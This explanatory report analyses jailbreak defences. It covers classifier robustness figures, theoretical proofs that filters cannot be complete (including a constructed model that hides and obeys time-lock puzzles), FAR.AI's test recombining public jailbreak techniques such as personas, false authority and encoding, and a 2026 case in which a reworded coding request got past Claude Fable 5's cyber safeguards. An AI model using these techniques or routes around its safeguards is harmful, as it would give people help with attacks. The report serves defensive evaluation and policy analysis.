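The new system needs much less extra computation than the earlier one, about 1 percent according to Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025. But their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new design.

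The evidence of greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that answers all eight questions. But its lower rate of serious jailbreaks is based on only one found in 198,000 attempts. If the final version were no stronger than the earlier design, testers would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. The volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

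Later automated attacks, including UK AISI's, have beaten classifiers of this kind, but the classifiers took far longer to beat than the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce UK AISI's attack, even with the institute's help.

### What the theoretical limits show

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues try to prove that filters can never be complete, using three arguments with different assumptions.

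The first rests on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a program that a user sends or requests would do something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

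Their next argument applies to real computers and concerns filters that see only the model's answer. Suppose the model can write its answer in any code the user specifies, and the user can decode it. A filter that doesn't know the code can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer is an encoded forbidden one. It would have to block every answer to be certain of stopping all the forbidden ones.

This result assumes the model can follow any such instruction without mistakes, which current models may not manage without tools. It also doesn't apply in the same form to a filter that reads the prompt as well as the output, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. Glukhov and colleagues leave out methods that examine a model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe.

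A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can reliably prevent this. But the user has to know which pieces to request and how to put them together, so the method helps experts more than novices.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, take a different approach, based on cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard example asks for the value of

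$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square the number *t* times in succession, and using more computers doesn't help.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits. The attacker then uses those digits to make the word choices that a prompt-writing program would normally make at random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle from the wording, solve it and carry out the request, but a much faster filter can't detect the puzzle.

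Under the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some way of writing harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model can't tell from the harmless ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. The proof constructs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, and doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude behaves like that. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as applying to any system that relies on filters.

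Ball, Gluch and colleagues admitted in 2025 that their model's behaviour might be contrived. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they argue that real models show similar behaviour, and that an outside filter ought to work for every model, so one exception is enough to make their case. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that a filter is guaranteed to work, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a particular filter will fail.

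The theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic for many products because companies want guards to be cheap. The theorem supports Wei and colleagues' view that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But not every safeguard meets the speed condition. Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. Its newer probe reads the model's internal activity, which the filters in the theorem can't do.

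Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that check answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure directly, such as the long-term effect of a complicated business plan. They note that a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Plain instructions for making a weapon are closer to that case. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, which is relevant to a provider that removes a known template and passes on the payload. It depends on a hidden signal in the prompt surviving the changes the filter is allowed to make.

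Despite these proofs, a provider can still recognise a template it has already stored. Checking whether a prompt contains a particular passage is a simple computation, and Glukhov and colleagues treat rules based on such checks separately from rules about meaning. They object that text can satisfy every rule of the first kind and still carry a forbidden meaning. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use a system and monitoring what users do, because those measures can reduce harm even when some attacks get through.

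## Judging a patched model by recombining public techniques

A provider that has patched its model still needs to test how well the patch works. Replaying old prompts is too easy a test, and an adaptive attacker with no budget limit will defeat almost any defense. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran a test of intermediate difficulty, in which Timm and colleagues combined jailbreak techniques, most of them already public, into new jailbreaks and tried these on the newest models from four companies. They were judging whole services, but the same design would work for a single patch.

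### Many jailbreaks from few parts

The researchers collected 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and added a small number of their own. The techniques fall into four groups:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document
- 21 additions that strengthen the attack, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or invented examples of the model complying
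- 17 transformations, which encode the text, translate it or turn it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer

A jailbreak in this test has one core strategy, any set of additions, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. That allows 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 combinations, or about 6.1 billion. Many of these combine parts that don't fit together, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million compatible combinations. The argument for blocking starts from the claim that working jailbreaks are few, which is much closer to true of the parts than of the jailbreaks people can build from them.

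The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that state no bad intent, which outside specialists reviewed. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful. Three automated graders scored each answer, which counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on topic, and contained at least half of the dangerous details listed for that request.

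Trying 1,500 jailbreaks on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million prompts. The researchers therefore narrowed the field in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. They ran the rest on all 72 requests. A jailbreak that succeeded on at least 54 of them (75 percent) counted as universal in that domain.

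Software assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced tester built the other 500 from the same parts, with the same even spread, but chose additions that tend to work. The tester did not tailor these jailbreaks to any particular model.

### Two models broke and two held

The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The cost per jailbreak is the amount the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found.

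| Model | Found among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Cost of each | Found among 500 expert-chosen jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. The jailbreaks caused nearly all of these successes. When the researchers sent the 360 requests ten times each without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, and each of the other models answered at most one.

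Attackers can evidently break some leading models by combining public techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test, estimates that a person could find some of these techniques in about fifteen minutes of searching. A blocklist of exact public prompts would miss the combinations.

But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 jailbreaks, as had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. Recombining public parts is therefore not enough to get past every provider's safeguards. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They tested each service as a whole, so they can't tell from their results which layer contributed most.

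Some evidence points to content screening. A service can reject a request before its model answers, and the researchers recorded how often each service rejected the technical requests this way when they used no jailbreak. The next table shows those rates alongside a different cost estimate: what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: plain requests rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests rejected |
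|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | over $14,200 | 80.6% | over $14,200 | 97.2% |
| Chemical | $102 | 38.9% | $307 | 2.8% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 2.8% | $393 | 0.0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0.0% | $316 | 0.0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0.0% | $581 | 0.0% |

Both services rejected most biological requests in advance, and the random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain, though it found some in every other domain. Early rejection can't fully explain the absence of universal jailbreaks, because OpenAI's service rejected only 2.8 percent of the technical chemical requests in advance, and no jailbreak was universal there either. GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the rest.

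The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but the estimate in the table makes it the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed. That estimate treats jailbreaks that share techniques as partly the same discovery, so the difference may mean that many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks used similar techniques. Both methods also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

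FAR.AI also tested the older Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A provider that announced only the biology result would be reporting a real improvement but omitting the four domains that showed no similar improvement.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is based on the same attacks. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably obtains usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it. Timm and colleagues treat failure as proof that a provider lacks defences its competitors already use, but they don't claim that a model that passes is secure.

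### How much a zero proves

Suppose a share *p* of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

If more than 0.3 percent of the combinations worked, a random search of 1,000 would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding none. Statisticians often estimate this upper limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, all unsuccessful. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3 percent is 300,000 jailbreaks, so the search result is consistent with any number from zero to 300,000. To bring the upper limit down to 1,000, the testers would have needed about 300,000 trials.

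The calculation assumes that the draws represent the whole space. Spreading them evenly over the core strategies helps, but it leaves only about 43 random jailbreaks for each strategy. If none of those 43 succeeds, the strategy's success rate could still be as high as 6.7 percent. The search could therefore miss a weakness that is confined to one strategy, even if it is fairly common there.

It also assumes that the test detects any universal jailbreak in the sample. On 600 answers labelled by hand, the graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 percent of real successes. If they miss answers at random, a jailbreak that works on every request will score about 76 percent on average, barely above the 75 percent bar. It would fall below the bar by chance in the final stage about a third of the time. After small losses in the earlier stages, roughly 65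 percent of such jailbreaks would pass all three. Allowing for this raises the upper limit from 0.3 to about 0.46 percent, or 460,000 combinations.

A jailbreak that truly works on 75 percent of requests would score far lower, about 57 percent, and would almost never count as universal. Finding no universal jailbreak is therefore very weak evidence that jailbreaks of that quality don't exist.

However, the graders probably don't miss answers at random. If they did, it would be hard to explain how 385 of the expert's 500 jailbreaks met the threshold on Grok 4.5. A jailbreak that works well may produce long, explicit answers that are easy to grade. But every confirmed success in the check came from Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained none, so the miss rate for the best-defended models is unknown.

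The expert's 500 failed jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are stronger evidence than the 1,000 random failures because the expert's jailbreaks are much more dangerous. Of the same 500, 77 percent worked on Grok 4.5 and 46 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.6 percent on the success rate of the expert's jailbreaks, which is higher than the limit for the random ones.

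From the zero result, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. The estimate uses the 0.3 percent limit, at which a random search would go through about 330 candidates before finding one that works. It is rough because Timm and colleagues give the same figure for an attacker who discards weak candidates after a quick check and for one who tests every candidate in full. For Grok and Gemini, the quick check cut the cost by a factor of about 4 to 11, so the minimum for an attacker who uses it could be well below $14,200.

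### Attacks that the test leaves out

The most important omission is attacks that adapt to their target. Timm and colleagues allowed a language model to rewrite a prompt once without seeing the answer, but they excluded adaptive searches such as PAIR because running one for every jailbreak and request would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The two zeros therefore apply only to attacks written in advance.

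Models do worse in tests that let people or programs continue a conversation. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons, with success rates of up to 88 percent. FAR.AI's random search had found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models tested. Cisco's test was easier for the attacker, because getting an answer to one request is much easier than getting answers to three-quarters of them, and a conversation gives the attacker more to work with.

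The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that the agency's investigators obtained viable attack plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) explains that the plans concerned a bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. One success on each platform shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often.

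How long an attack of this kind takes can be more informative than whether it succeeds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies describes a series of tests in which every system eventually failed, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A model's resistance had little to do with its capability, so Davies credited investment in engineering.

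FAR.AI also sent no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would top the leaderboard. Anthropic's service rejected all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 answered, even without a jailbreak. That is an excellent result only if the service still helps chemists and security staff with ordinary work. The safety index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids rewarding blanket refusal by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. Its score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to refusals.

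### The value of a jailbroken answer

Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and on topic, but not whether they were correct. This would matter less if jailbreaks made models much worse at their tasks. Earlier research had found such a loss, called the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a cipher or maintain an elaborate role may have less capacity left for the question.

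In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance less as models improve. Researchers at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 percent.

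The loss was larger on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on those that mainly require knowledge. It also grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added. FAR.AI's combinations stack several techniques, so some may weaken an answer more than a simple jailbreak would. In a preliminary test on a task where the model had to act on its own, a few of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40 percent. Someone who wants a model to carry out a long operation may therefore lose more performance than someone who only wants facts.

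Neither attackers nor defenders can count on that loss. The most effective jailbreak in the study was UK AISI's automated attack, which got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology questions past Anthropic's classifiers. It reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2 percent. Versions that evaded the classifier better didn't make the answers any worse.

Given these results, even a small failure rate can matter. If a patch stops 99.7 percent of combinations but one of the remaining jailbreaks is universal within a domain, anyone who has it can ask many questions in that domain and get answers nearly as good as the unprotected model's. They can also share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

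### Newer models and other leaderboards

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, and the models it tested in July already have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures newer ones by the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026, it gave these rates:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
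| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models are again ahead of Google's, though by much less than in FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's models, and this test did find some breaks, but the results are compatible because a jailbreak that works on 3 percent of requests would almost certainly fail FAR.AI's first stage.

Gray Swan also pays the public to attack models and lets them adapt their attacks as they go. Its tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved at least one. Every model in its latest contest was broken, at rates ranging from 0.3 percent of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

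Grok may have improved a great deal since July. That month, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08 on a security index from 0 to 100. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31. If the score reflects a real change, a weak provider can catch up within months. However, F5 Labs uses its own attacks, and only a repeat of FAR.AI's test would show whether the combinations that broke Grok 4.5 still work.

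### A checklist for a claimed patch

1. **Fix the target.** Record the exact model version, the product or interface, and the filters in use. Run the same attacks with the patch on and off, if the provider allows it.
2. **Replay the original jailbreak.** Use new harmful requests, and repeat the test on every later model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
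3. **Recombine its parts.** Mix the techniques in the jailbreak with other public ones, both at random and with an expert's help. Report each domain separately.
4. **Let attackers adapt.** State how much time, money and access they had, and how long the first success took.
5. **Put a limit on every zero.** Give the number of trials, the largest failure rate compatible with them, and the share of real successes that the grader misses.
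6. **Count the harmless requests that fail.** Include ordinary work in the same subject, since that is where a broad patch is most likely to get in the way.
7. **Grade what still gets through.** The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity scale that considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, as Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).
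8. **Have an outsider check the verdict.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that companies have an incentive to play down the severity of jailbreaks that researchers report to them.

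## A patch demanded by a government: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to fix a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or take the model off the market. Anthropic withdrew the model that night and brought it back on July 1 with a new safeguard against the reported technique. In the weeks between, the company, officials and outside experts argued over the jailbreak, and they often seem to have had different kinds of fix in mind.

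### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of companies that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass requests on sensitive topics, including cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions.

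The safeguards did very well against known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But Anthropic warned that UK AISI had made progress towards one, and that preventing them all was probably impossible.

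By June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

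Accounts of the next day differ. Herrera and Nolan write that the administration demanded a fix or a withdrawal. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Ninety minutes would be enough to add a phrase to a blocklist, but hardly enough to build and evaluate a classifier, even at the speed Anthropic reported in 2025.

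A letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad, but these also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

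### An ordinary request

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave the most detailed account of Amazon's findings by an outsider after reading the research paper, which Anthropic had sent her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several models code with security flaws, some already public and others planted by the researchers. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they simply asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

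Moussouris denies that this was a jailbreak, because people who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says that Anthropic is not paying her. She had read the paper, but other experts could not check her reading of it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This doesn't necessarily contradict Moussouris, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw. The same code can therefore help a defender or an attacker.

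This report has so far defined a jailbreak as something that gets an answer the safeguards should refuse. The disagreement is about what they should refuse. Fable 5 refused one request but answered another that led to much the same information. Officials could reasonably conclude that a safeguard had failed, while Moussouris thinks the model should have answered both requests.

### How serious it was

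Anthropic tested whether the technique gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. More than 100 security experts and technology executives similarly argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding security flaws but not uniquely so, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

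The government described a far more dangerous jailbreak. Administration officials say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The article gives no technical details to support this. Nolan relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish the reason for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

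Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the software flaws described in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A test on a flaw that less capable models can also find can't show what Fable 5 would do with the same request and a harder piece of software. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. To check that, a tester would need to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

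Anthropic explains the gap between the two descriptions by saying that it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

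A wide margin gives a provider early warning, since an attacker may enter it before reaching anything dangerous. It also makes embarrassing reports more likely, because each harmless answer from inside the margin looks like a safeguard failure.

Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The right-hand column applies them to the public evidence on Amazon's technique.

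| Criterion | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|
| Capability gain over existing tools | None on the reported flaws, by Anthropic's tests; officials claimed far more |
| Breadth of tasks it works for | Finding flaws and, in one case, demonstrating an exploit |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Ease of discovery | Very high, because programmers ask for repairs every day |

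The technique could therefore be very easy to find and still do little harm. A score that combined the four criteria too crudely would not show this.

### The government's reasons

Officials had a case for a pause even without proof of the worst claim. Anthropic itself had said that the model's cyber abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. Outsiders had bypassed those safeguards within days, and nobody in government could yet know what else the method could make the model do.

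They also objected to Anthropic's response. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

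At a congressional hearing in July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the rules did not require them to.

The weakest part of the government's case is that it published no standard. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a standing process in which officials reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and match their response to the risk. Officials may have done some of this privately, but the public could not tell what Anthropic had to achieve to get its model back.

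### Three different demands

A demand to "fix the jailbreak" can mean blocking one prompt, blocking a technique, or blocking all jailbreaks.

A blocklist blocks specific prompts, so it suits DAN, whose long and peculiar wording hardly anyone would type by accident. Amazon's technique had little distinctive wording. If Anthropic had put the request on a blocklist, it would have blocked one of the most common instructions programmers give a coding model, and an attacker could still have asked for the same repair in other words.

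A better matching method can't fully solve this. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who ask for repairs to insecure code is planning an attack. If they all send the same kind of request, a filter that checks only the prompt must either let the attacker through or block the other 999 people too. Removing the template and passing on the payload wouldn't help either, because these requests contain only the payload.

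Blocking a technique means recognising what the user is trying to get, however they word the request. Here the user asked for repairs to get a list of security flaws, and perhaps a working exploit. A classifier can learn to recognise this from examples, particularly if it is also given the code and the model's answer.

No provider knows how to block all jailbreaks. Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts, officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that every current model is vulnerable to some form of jailbreak and that there is no known technical fix. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* makes the same point about every provider. Even if a company achieved perfect resistance, no finite test, including FAR.AI's in July, could prove it.

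Some of the officials' complaints fit only this last demand. One official told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true of every company that releases a language model. Anthropic objected that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a strong objection to a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't fix this one, and the company largely did so within three weeks.

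On June 26 the government let a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in the Commerce Department's letter, which Reuters saw. None of the listed terms requires a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can bring the controls back if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

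### What the new safeguard blocked, and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the specific technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

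The 99 percent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, how far they differed from Amazon's prompts, or whether anyone revised them after each block. The figure also doesn't cover other ways of finding software flaws.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For flagged requests, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which the company says that the new classifiers "target and block more cybersecurity tasks", so they may block more than the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

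Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders, but if the 99 percent figure holds up, she was wrong about the fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the burden falls on organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos 5. She adds that attackers can use other models that would find the same flaws.

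Passing a request to Opus 4.8 disrupts users much less than refusing it, and a programmer with a simple bug may lose very little. But it also limits what the patch can achieve, because Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the flaws in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration. Someone who repeats the technique may therefore get the same information from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The patch mainly keeps people from using Fable 5's greater skill on harder targets, which is a sensible aim, though Amazon's examples didn't test it.

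Anthropic's June announcements don't include enough information to weigh that benefit against the disruption to programmers. The launch figure of less than 5 percent covers sessions on every sensitive topic, and the company gave no matching figure for the new classifier. A useful comparison would be to run the same ordinary coding tasks through both versions and report how many went to Opus 4.8 and how many of those it failed to complete.
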